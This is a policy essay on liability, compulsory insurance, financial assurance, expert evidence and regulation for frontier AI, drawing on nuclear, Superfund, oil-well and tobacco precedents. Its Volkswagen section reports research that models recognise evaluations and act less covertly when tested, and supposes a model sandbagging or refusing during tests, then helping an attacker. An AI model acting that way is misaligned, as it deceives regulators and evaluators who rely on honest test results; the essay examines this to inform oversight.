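Victims of a nuclear accident can get money quickly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that at Three Mile Island, insurance adjusters gave living expenses to families who had left the area, and some families later returned what they hadn't spent. The last lawsuit over the accident wasn't resolved until 2003. No American accident has yet cost more than the private insurance layer, so the pool that covers losses above it is untested.

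Critics call the limit a subsidy because the industry doesn't pay to insure against damage above it. The limit's value to the industry depends on how likely a very large accident is. If an accident at one reactor did $90 billion of damage, about $74 billion would lie above the limit. If the chance of such an accident were 1 in 100,000 per year, the limit would be worth about $740,000 a year for each reactor. At 1 in 10,000, it would be worth about $7.4 million. Owners would have part of this benefit even without the Act, since an owner that went bankrupt couldn't pay $90 billion. Supporters answer that victims might wait longer for compensation, or never get it, under ordinary tort law, according to the Congressional Research Service.

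The Act does more to compensate victims than to deter accidents. The pool charges the same amount for every reactor, so a company whose only reactor caused $16 billion of damage would pay about $166 million, or 1%. Without the Act, it could lose everything it owned. The private insurer inspects plants and adjusts its premiums for safety, but the average premium is only about $1.5 million a year per site. The owner would also lose an expensive reactor, which gives it a strong reason for care apart from tort liability. An AI company might not have that reason, because its computers could survive a disaster its model caused.

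Most of the remaining pressure on reactor owners to be careful comes from regulation. Nobody may run a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can inspect the plant and revoke the licence. The licence also makes the insurance compulsory, because an owner who doesn't buy it isn't allowed to operate. If Congress copied the insurance for AI without the licensing, it would limit what developers pay and leave them with much less reason to be careful.

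A pool for AI developers would also be harder to set up than the nuclear one. Six frontier developers would have to put in $2.5 billion each to match what the operators of 95 reactors can raise, and some might not have the money. Nuclear law exempts reactors below 100 megawatts from the pool, which makes sense because a small reactor holds less radioactive material. A similar exemption for small AI companies would be harder to justify, because a small company can build a very dangerous model.

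The precedent therefore supports using regulation as the main tool and liability as a supplement. Weil can fairly cite it as evidence that compulsory insurance is workable and that victims need not be required to prove carelessness. But it gives little support for relying on lawsuits as the main protection against the largest disasters, since Congress limited the damages and gave a regulator the power to decide who may run a reactor.

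## Environmental law: strict liability and proof of ability to pay

The Superfund law of 1980, formally the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), makes nearly every company connected with a toxic waste site liable for cleaning it up, with no limit like the one the Price-Anderson Act sets for nuclear power. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 lies between the two. It imposes strict liability but caps damages, and it requires companies to prove in advance that they can pay. This proof, called financial assurance, can take the form of a bond, insurance or reserved funds. Economists have tested the judgment-proof theory by measuring how companies responded to rules like these.

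### Who pays under Superfund

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025), four groups are liable: a site's current owners and operators, those who owned or ran it at the time of the dumping, the companies that sent their waste there, and the transporters who chose the site. Courts treat this liability as strict, and EPA's *Superfund Liability* states that a company is liable even if it followed industry standards. The EPA explains elsewhere that the government only has to show that a company's type of waste was at the site, without tracing the pollution to that company's waste.

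Liability is also joint and several, so the government can collect the whole cost from any one company if nobody can separate the harm that each did. Suppose three companies used a landfill that costs $40 million to clean up, and two have since gone bankrupt. The third owes the full $40 million, even if it sent only a tenth of the waste. It can sue the other two for their shares, but they have no money left to pay.

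Companies are liable for waste they dumped before the law existed. This liability raises money for cleanup but cannot deter the dumping, which has already happened.

Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that when several companies have handled an AI model, they will blame one another. Joint liability would help because a victim could collect from whichever company had money and leave the companies to argue over how to split the bill. This would be hard on a company that played only a minor part. Congress heard the same complaint about Superfund and wrote exemptions for lenders in 1996, for scrap recyclers in 1999 and, in 2002, for companies that had sent a site less than 110 gallons of liquid waste or 200 pounds of solid waste.

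Even under Superfund, the EPA cannot collect from a company with no money. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, list claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the EPA recovered only a fraction of each claim. A federal trust fund pays for cleanup when nobody else can. Special taxes on industry supplied most of the fund until they expired in 1995. General taxpayers then paid more of the cost until Congress reinstated some of the taxes in 2021 and 2022.

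### The Oil Pollution Act and Deepwater Horizon

Under the Oil Pollution Act, the company responsible for an offshore well must pay the full cost of removing spilled oil, but the Act originally capped the company's liability for damages at $75 million. Large ships need a certificate of financial responsibility from the Coast Guard. The owner of an offshore facility in federal waters must show that it can pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on how much oil the facility could spill in the worst case.

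The cap does not protect a company that was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety regulation. Obeying the rules therefore limits a company's liability without removing it, which is a compromise between the strong and weak compliance defences proposed for AI.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and left BP's well leaking into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. By early 2018 BP put the total cost at about $65 billion before tax. The $75 million liability cap did not apply to the roughly $14 billion spent on cleanup, but the remaining $51 billion was nearly 700 times the cap.

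BP waived the liability cap in 2010 and, under pressure from the White House, agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims. It would probably have lost the cap anyway, since a federal judge found in 2014 that it had been grossly negligent. The cap does not apply to fines. BP agreed to pay about $4 billion to settle criminal charges, and its later settlement of about $20.8 billion with the federal government and five Gulf states included a civil penalty of $5.5 billion.

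BP also had the money to pay, having earned more than $16 billion in 2009, and it wanted to keep drilling in American waters. A small company with the same well could have gone bankrupt, and regulators could have required it to set aside or insure at most $150 million, about 0.2% of what the disaster cost BP. The case shows that the law can make a rich company pay for a very large accident. It is weaker evidence that the threat of paying makes such a company careful enough, because BP faced that threat before the explosion.

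### How companies avoid liability

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers that take years to appear, such as workplace exposure that later causes disease. The delay lets a company move the dangerous work to a small separate firm, which may have closed or have no money by the time sick workers sue. Changes in liability rules in the early 1970s made this more attractive, and Ringleb and Wiggins examined whether small corporations then entered risky industries faster than others. They attributed a rise of roughly 20% in the number of small corporations between 1967 and 1980 to companies trying to avoid liability.

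However, the number of new firms is only indirect evidence, because small firms can enter a market for ordinary commercial reasons when liability increases, even if all of them could pay what they owed. Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, compared American states that adopted strict liability for pollution at different times and found that it made releases rarer and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown.

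Akey and Appel have stronger evidence because they could follow individual plants. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts made a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary's clean-up if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. Other courts already used a narrower test. In 1998, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent is liable as an operator only if it directly operated the polluting facility. The ruling gave parents new protection in regions where courts had used the broader test and changed little elsewhere.

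Over the next five years, subsidiaries' plants in the affected regions released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. They also made 15–17% fewer of the changes to equipment and production that reduce pollution. Akey and Appel found no measurable change in output or employment, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they did less to prevent it. The increase came mainly from subsidiaries in poor financial health, as the judgment-proof theory predicts, since a parent needs the protection only if its subsidiary can't pay.

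In a later study, described in the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*, each extra layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. That figure is harder to interpret than the Bestfoods results, because companies with dirtier businesses may choose to have more layers. But the Bestfoods results alone are a good reason to make an AI company guarantee the debts of any subsidiary that develops its riskiest models.

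### What happens when companies must prove they can pay

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond or similar security. The standard bonds ran from $25,000 for up to ten wells to $250,000 for a hundred or more. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month the state had assigned. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could therefore compare producers that already needed a bond with similar producers that did not yet need one.

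The requirement raised the share of producers leaving the industry that year by about five percentage points, from a base of about 11%, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28% left, compared with 7% of the largest fifth. The number of unplugged wells abandoned by departing companies fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Smaller producers also cut their output by about 5%, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

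The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that small drillers broke fewer water protection rules after the change, while large drillers' record stayed about the same. Insurers based the price of cover on a driller's finances and safety record. The bonds were small, so much of their effect probably came from the need to persuade an insurer.

A study of underground fuel tanks shows how much the price of coverage matters. Federal rules from 1988 required gas stations and other tank owners to have $1 million of coverage for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to provide it for a flat fee, typically about $100 per tank a year. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. One large insurer's prices in 2004 ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a very old single-walled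 one.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Leaks a year per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Leaks a year per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, estimate that private insurance prevented about 3,200 leaks in Michigan over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. They assume that without private insurance, Michigan's leak rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's did. But Michigan started with more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate would instead have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

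Private insurance did not replace regulation here. Federal rules also required leak detection by 1993 and corrosion protection by 1998. An EPA official told Yin and colleagues that states did not always use their power to refuse payment to owners who broke these rules, partly because refusing would have left the pollution in the ground. A public AI compensation fund could likewise have to choose between punishing a careless developer and paying its victims.

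### Bonds that fall short

A bond protects the public only if it is large enough, and bonds for oil and gas wells seldom are. Owners have to plug wells at the end of their lives to stop leaks. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* compares the possible cost of plugging and cleaning up wells in Texas with the bonds the state holds. *Decommissioning Responsibility and Liability in the Gulf of Mexico* (Noe, 2024) gives the Interior Department's estimates for offshore oil and gas. On federal land, a company can cover all its wells in a state with a $500,000 bond, although plugging one well and restoring the surface costs $71,000 on average, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025).

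| What the bonds cover | Bonds | Estimated cost | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells in Texas | $565 million | $37.9 billion | 1.5% |
| Offshore oil and gas | About $3.5 billion | $40–70 billion | 5–9% |
| 100 wells on federal land in one state, minimum bond | $500,000 | $7.1 million | 7% |

A bond smaller than the clean-up cost can still work if the company wants to keep drilling and needs the regulator's goodwill. That incentive weakens near the end of a well's life, when the company has little left to lose. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, finds that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue companies. After a transfer, a well produces about as much as similar wells but is less likely to be plugged. On Resources Radio's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, Armitage recommended requiring an adequate bond from the start of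 a well's life.

Regulators in Texas report more than 10,000 orphan wells, which have no known owner to hold responsible, according to Mother Jones (2025). In 2021, the federal government promised states $4.7 billion to deal with such wells, including more than $300 million for Texas. Taxpayers do better offshore, where former owners remain liable. When Fieldwood Energy went bankrupt in 2020 with about $9 billion of clean-up obligations, co-owners and previous owners took on nearly all of them.

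### Requiring financial assurance from AI developers

Congress could set the amount by statute, but the Oil Pollution Act shows how slowly a statutory amount can be updated. The Act requires the government to raise its caps with inflation at least every three years. Yet the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2014) was still proposing to raise the offshore cap from $75 million to $133.65 million to make up for inflation since 1990. The cap rose to $167.8 million in 2023, again only to account for inflation (Federal Register, *Oil Spill Financial Responsibility Adjustment of the Limit of Liability*, 2023). An AI agency would need to revise its figure much more often, because models' abilities change within months.

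The agency would also need to estimate the harm. For wells, it can multiply their number by the cost of plugging one. For an offshore rig, it can work out the largest likely spill. For AI, it could test how well a model hacks and then estimate the cost of a major cyberattack, but the estimate would depend heavily on which attack it assumed. Trout's proposed minimum of $2 billion would cover about 2% of a disaster as costly as Fukushima.

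The comparison with pollution is weakest on insurance pricing, because AI catastrophes have no loss record. Yin and colleagues cite an EPA estimate of 6,300 new fuel tank leaks a year in the United States, so insurers can learn which tanks leak and what a leak costs. Insurers may soon see enough break-ins by escaped AI agents to price those, but the claims would help them price a catastrophe only if the same failures cause both.

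A well owner gets its bond back after plugging the well, which an inspector can check, but an AI model has no such endpoint. A developer that runs a model on its own computers could shut it down, delete it and recover its bond some years later, once most victims have had time to sue. It should not get the bond back by selling the model to a company with few assets, or the AI industry would repeat what happened with old wells. A law could prevent this by keeping the original developer liable after a sale, as already happens with offshore wells.

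Small developers would find assurance hardest to buy. In Texas, many small producers left the industry, which did some good because they included those with the worst environmental records. But requiring a large bond from every AI developer would also drive out many harmless start-ups. The agency could instead base the amount on the model's capabilities, so that most companies building on other developers' models would owe little or nothing. A small company with a dangerous model would need a rich partner to guarantee its debts. If the government offered cheap cover at a flat fee instead, the company would have the same weak incentives as tank owners under the state funds.

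Publishers of open-weight models might have to maintain the bond forever, because copies stay in use after support ends. An insurer could not inspect the people who run the copies or charge them for the risk. The publisher could buy cover for a fixed period, but after that the victims would bear the loss. Requiring full and permanent cover would in practice ban open release of the models it applied to. Legislators may want such a ban for the most dangerous models, but they should decide on it directly rather than let it result from the price of a bond.

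Any compulsory scheme also depends on insurers staying in the market, and they can leave quickly. *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, an article from the Cato Institute, reports that in 1983 at least a dozen American insurers offered pollution cover and more than 40 had formed a pool to share the risk, but that by the end of 1984 only about eight remained worldwide, two of which covered heavy risks such as chemical plants. If AI insurers withdrew like this after a bad year, developers without the money to cover themselves would have to stop work, or the government would have to lower the requirement or provide the cover itself.

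## Courts, regulators and the writing of safety standards

Under nearly every proposal for governing AI, somebody must judge how much care is enough, whether a jury after the harm or an agency before it. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse questions about biological weapons, but an attacker gets around the refusals and makes a pathogen that kills people. Both a jury and an agency would have to decide whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, a hard technical question even for specialists.

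### How a court handles a technical question

If the victims' families sue, each side hires its own experts. The families' expert might testify that a reasonable developer would have removed certain virology papers from the training data, and the developer's expert might reply that nobody had shown this to work. Ramakrishnan expects families like these to have trouble finding an expert. Former employees of the frontier developers founded many of the leading independent testing organisations, and some probably still own shares in the companies they left. These organisations can test models only as long as the developers let them, so they could lose access if they testify against a developer.

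The judge decides whether the jury may hear each expert. Federal courts and most states follow some version of the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), under which the judge considers whether the expert's method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its error rate is, whether any standards control its use, and whether other specialists accept it. Methods for testing AI models do badly on most of these points. They change within months, many appear without peer review, and few have a known error rate. This hurts plaintiffs more than defendants, because plaintiffs have to prove breach. If the judge excludes their only expert on breach, they will usually lose before trial. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would let some of them reach a jury without an expert, but it helps less here, since it isn't obvious that a model has malfunctioned when a skilled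 attacker tricks it.

Few judges have the training to do this screening well. About 7% of federal judges have an undergraduate degree in science or technology. When *Daubert* went back to the court of appeals in 1995, the judges called themselves "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses". *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 400 state judges about the *Daubert* criteria. The judges overwhelmingly supported the screening role, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability (the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof) and only 4% clearly understood error rates.

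That survey is 25 years old, and later evidence is somewhat more favorable to judges. *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), a survey of 164 judges from 39 states, found that they underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, though much less than lay people and lawyers did. Judges with more training reported excluding more of the forensic evidence they saw. The training may have made them stricter, or stricter judges may seek out more training. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), which federal judges use as a handbook, now has a guide to AI.

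Judges can appoint a neutral expert but seldom do, because they expect the two sides to present the evidence. In *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*, Faigman (2025) suggests sending the parties' expert reports to independent reviewers, as a scientific journal would. He co-founded a company that offered this service, and a Mississippi court used it in a dispute over auditing. The company closed in 2020. Many lawyers had wanted reviews that supported their side, and several judges told him they would rather use a non-profit.

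### Judging after the harm

Jurors in a negligence case should consider only what the developer could have known before the accident, but they already know that the accident happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much this knowledge affects judgments. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a taped hearing about a city that had built a drawbridge. An operator who could raise the bridge when a flood threatened would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the probability of the harm. The city therefore needed an operator only if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

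One group heard the evidence presented as a planning meeting before any flood, and 24% of them wanted to hire an operator. The others heard almost the same testimony presented as a trial, after a flood had damaged a bakery, and 57% of them found the city negligent for not hiring one. In half of the trials, the judge warned participants about hindsight and told them to imagine how events could have turned out differently. The warning made almost no difference, as 56% of those who heard it held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who didn't.

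The participants were students who decided alone, and nobody told the mock jurors that the bakery had the burden of proof, which may have exaggerated the gap. Professional judges may do no better. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes an experiment in which judges who knew the outcome of a criminal case considered the harm more foreseeable and found negligence more often. Other studies of judges have given mixed results.

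Alternatively, the planners may have been the ones who were wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate a danger that has never materialised. In their scenario, the river had reached dangerous levels in only 5 of the past 60 years (about 8%), which supports the planners' judgement. But the new bridge could trap ice and boats, a danger not reflected in the old records. Developers and regulators face the same difficulty with a new AI model, because both have to judge it with little history to go on.

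Strict liability mostly avoids this problem, but Weil's punitive damages would bring it back. He can tolerate juries' errors about the risk of catastrophe only if they aren't consistently too high or too low, and the participants who knew about the flood gave higher estimates of its probability. Knowing about a small accident might also raise a jury's estimate of the risk of a larger one, although the experiment didn't test that.

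### How an agency handles the same question

Unlike a court, an agency can hire specialists permanently. To judge the risk that a model will help someone make biological weapons, they need access to the model, preferably including a version that does not refuse requests, because an attacker may find a way to remove the refusals. To make a binding rule, an American agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to the important ones and explain its final decision. A company that dislikes the rule can then challenge it in court.

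The Supreme Court made some of those challenges easier in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they still defer to an agency's findings of fact and to its choices within any discretion that Congress gave it.

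If Congress let an agency block models with "catastrophic capabilities", a judge would decide whether those words covered a model that could help someone kill 30 people. The agency would still mostly decide whether its experiments showed that a particular model could do so, unless its reasoning was arbitrary. Congress can limit the effect of *Loper Bright* by stating clearly which decisions it leaves to the agency. The Court mentioned "reasonable" as a word that can give an agency flexibility, which would help whoever enforced the duty of care in the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft.

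Faigman treats *Loper Bright* as part of a wider shift of scientific questions to judges. The day before that ruling, the Supreme Court suspended an EPA air pollution plan in an opinion that repeatedly confused nitrogen oxides, which form smog, with nitrous oxide, which is laughing gas. The Court corrected the error. Judges still face technical questions when lawmakers choose regulation over liability.

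Agencies have an advantage only if governments pay for the expertise, and the United States has paid for very little. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform.

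| Body | Size | Can it demand access to a model? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | $10 million a year | No, companies cooperate voluntarily | No |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | About $80 million a year, over 100 technical staff in 2025 | No, it tests by agreement | No |
| AI Office (EU) | About 125 staff in 2025 | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes, it can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU and fine its maker |

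IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the American centre's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, including a loan, and estimates that even a minimal version would need $26 million. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The trade news site FedScoop reports that the bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise the funding to $100 million but withdrew it because he couldn't tell how much the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported the amendment.

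The centre's independence is also in doubt. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The administration finished a voluntary testing framework in August, but it was still not public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

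As of late 2026, US courts and regulators are probably both poorly equipped to judge whether a frontier developer has taken enough care. The British institute shows that a government can build a testing staff if it pays for one, and $80 million is tiny beside the hundreds of billions of dollars the industry spends each year. Training thousands of judges, most of whom will never hear an AI case, would be much harder.

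### Four ways to specify safety

Whether a court or a regulator does the judging, the law has to state what it requires of developers. It can specify what they must do, what result they must achieve or how they must manage the risk, or it can leave those decisions to them and make them pay if harm results. The table applies each approach to a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

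| Approach | What the law might require | What the authority checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | Remove papers on listed pathogens from the training data and block questions about them | Whether the developer took those steps |
| Performance standard | Show that novices with the model do no better at the key laboratory tasks than novices with only a search engine | The result of the test |
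| Management-based rule | Write a plan for finding and controlling the risk, and follow it | The plan and the records |
| Liability | Take reasonable care, or pay for any harm | The harm and, in negligence, the developer's conduct |

The prescriptive rule is the easiest to check, but its list of pathogens will go out of date. The rule also forces a developer that has found a better safeguard to keep paying for the old one, and it gives developers no reason to fix a gap in the list.

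A performance standard lets the developer choose its own safeguards, but somebody has to design a test that measures the real danger. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of questions, built by the company Scale with the American centre, to help agencies judge the risk from AI models in chemistry. How well a model answers questions is easier to measure than how much it helps a person succeed in a laboratory, which takes experiments with human volunteers. Those experiments are expensive, so they tend to be small. Suppose 2 of 20 volunteers complete a task without the model and 6 of 20 complete it with the model. The success rate is three times as high with the model, but if the model gave no help and 8 of the 40 volunteers were going to succeed anyway, chance alone would put at least 6 of them in the group with the model about 12%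 of the time. This evidence might not be enough for a regulator that has to prove danger and certainly would not be enough for a developer that has to prove safety, so the burden of proof may matter more than the wording of the standard.

Management-based rules suit a risk that companies understand better than the government does. Food safety law, for example, requires processors to identify where contamination could occur and control it there. California's law on frontier AI likewise requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. But a developer can faithfully follow a bad plan. An inspector can easily confirm that the developer ran the tests it promised, but needs nearly as much expertise as the developer to see that they were the wrong tests.

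Liability does not require the government to produce a list, test or plan. But if an attacker used a model to help make a biological weapon, the damage could exceed what its developer could pay, and the victims might never learn which model was used.

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard economist and lawyer, set out the usual way to choose between precise and vague requirements in his 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards*. In his terms, a rule's content is set before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, while a standard's content is set afterwards, as when a court decides whether a driver's speed was excessive. Rules cost more to write because someone has to do the research in advance, but standards cost more to use because people who want to obey must predict what a court will decide, and the court has to work it out in each case. Rules are therefore better for situations that come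 up often in similar form, and standards for rare or varied ones.

Suppose a detailed biosecurity rule costs $10 million to write and a general duty of reasonable care costs $1 million. For each new model, a developer spends $50,000 finding out what the rule requires. Under the general duty, it would instead spend $500,000 on lawyers and experts to predict what a court would consider reasonable. The rule costs $9 million more to write but saves $450,000 per model, so it pays for itself after 20 models. If six frontier developers release two models a year each, that takes 20 months. A rule that goes out of date within a year would cost more than it saved, unless it also made developers safer. It might, because people are more likely to obey a law if they can cheaply learn what it requires, as Kaplow points out.

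Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards is separate from the choice between courts and agencies. An agency can enforce a vague duty, as it would under the Senate draft, and a court can create something close to a rule when later defendants can learn from its first decision what to do, though most cases settle before a court decides them.

### Volkswagen and models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years. In 2015 the EPA announced that software in the cars recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which barely moves in a laboratory, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars with measuring equipment on board. About 11 million cars worldwide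 had the software. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion to settle with American authorities and car owners, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

AI models can also tell when someone is testing them. Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations to sort (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported the same year that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions, when they believed they were being tested.

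A model that can tell when it is being tested for biological weapons risk might refuse every dangerous request, or perform badly on purpose, and then behave differently for an attacker. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat on emissions tests, but a model could learn similar behavior in training without anyone at the company intending it. The developer might then give the regulator a false result in good faith. Penalties for fraud wouldn't apply to that developer, but strict liability would if harm followed.

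Like the West Virginia researchers, a regulator can look at behaviour outside the official test. It could check samples of real use, or run unannounced tests that closely imitate it. It would need a legal right to the data, which the American centre doesn't have. Open-weight models are harder still to check, because nobody can observe most of the copies.

### Safety frameworks as a measure of care

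A jury deciding what a reasonable developer would have done needs something to compare the defendant with. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others have published frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they promise to add at each level of danger. If a developer promised to test for help with biological weapons before every release and then skipped the test, the victims' lawyers would surely show the jury that promise.

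Courts usually let a jury consider a company's own rules but don't treat them as the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told the jury that the store's safety manual was evidence of what ordinary care required. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a company may ask more of itself than the law does. If its rules became the legal standard, a company would have a reason to promise less. AI developers have the same reason to write vague safety frameworks, and California's law may strengthen it by exposing large developers to civil penalties if they break their own frameworks.

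The jury can also consider what other developers do, since an industry's normal practice is evidence of reasonable care, though not conclusive evidence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned their crews about. Few tug owners supplied working radios at the time. Learned Hand, the judge behind the formula in the flood experiment, found the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could reach the same conclusion about AI developers if all their frameworks left out a cheap safeguard. This runs against Weil's expectation that courts will ask only about well-established techniques, but a plaintiff would need a persuasive expert to win on this argument.

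Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider going further by imposing extra damages on a developer, and personal liability on its directors, if it caused a catastrophe after leaving out a specific precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm. The most careful developer would raise the standard for the others, without an agency or jury having to invent one. But developers might agree, openly or not, to keep expensive safeguards out of use, since a precaution that nobody had adopted couldn't count against any of them.

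## What lawsuits bring to light

To prove that a developer skipped a test or ignored a warning, a victim usually needs the developer's own records. American courts make each side hand over relevant documents and give testimony before trial, a process called discovery. Discovery has forced tobacco and chemical companies to give up files that no government agency had seen, and some legal scholars defend lawsuits partly for that reason.

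### How discovery works

Discovery normally starts only if the case survives a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the victim would have no claim even if everything in the complaint were true. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has also required complaints to contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. *Discovery as Regulation*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, treats the cost of discovery as one of the Court's reasons. The requirement is a problem for someone hurt by an AI model, because the facts they need may be in the developer's files.

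The two sides then request documents from each other, and a long fight can follow. In 1994 Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross sued the big tobacco companies. Walburn (1999), one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, describes the case in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*. The companies objected to almost every request, and their lawyers claimed not to understand phrases such as "smoking and health". The plaintiffs needed 16 months and eight trial court orders to get the companies' indexes of their own documents.

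Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before trial, in depositions. Thomas Osdene, a senior research official at Philip Morris, invoked his right not to incriminate himself when lawyers asked about a handwritten note. In it he wrote that documents should go to a laboratory in Cologne, and that he would destroy important ones sent to his home.

Confidential legal advice and material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit are privileged, so a company can withhold them. The tobacco companies claimed this protection for much scientific research. The Minnesota courts eventually made them hand over about 40,000 such documents. Many contained science and no legal advice, and others fell under an exception for communications connected with a crime or fraud. One of the documents, a 1955 review by an R.J. Reynolds scientist of studies linking smoking to lung cancer, had been in the lawyers' files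 for 40 years.

Documents handed over in a lawsuit do not automatically become public. Judges often issue protective orders that forbid the victim's lawyers to show them to anyone outside the case. The public may see them if a lawyer uses them at trial, if a judge unseals them, or if a settlement requires publication. Minnesota's tobacco settlement kept the document depositories open to the public, and in 2006 a federal judge ordered the companies to keep supplying the one in Minnesota, according to MPR News' *Tobacco companies must keep turning over documents to Minnesota* (2006).

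### Why regulators may not know

Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, argues in *When All Else Fails* (2006) that lawsuits are sometimes the only way to get safer products when manufacturers conceal the information needed to judge them. She disputes the common view that regulators are always better than courts at making products safe.

McGarity explains in *The complementary roles of common law courts and federal agencies* why an agency may not find this information itself. American law requires chemical companies, under criminal penalty, to tell the EPA immediately if they learn that a substance poses a substantial risk. But this duty is hard to enforce, and checking compliance has been the EPA's lowest priority for regional inspections. The EPA can also order companies to test a chemical, but it must first show, for example, that the chemical may pose an unreasonable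 risk, and it has rarely used this power. A plaintiff's lawyer, by contrast, has a strong incentive to search a company's files for evidence that it knew of the danger.

Wagner's argument is strongest when the company has studied the danger and hidden the results. If nobody has studied it, discovery will uncover little, and a regulator that can order tests has the advantage.

### Tobacco, PFAS and social media

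Minnesota's lawyers obtained about 35 million pages in four years. The pages included a 1958 report by three British scientists who had visited nearly every American tobacco company. All but one of the people they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer. In a 1969 memo, William Dunn of Philip Morris called cigarette smoke a drug but warned of "dangerous FDA implications" if that view spread outside the company.

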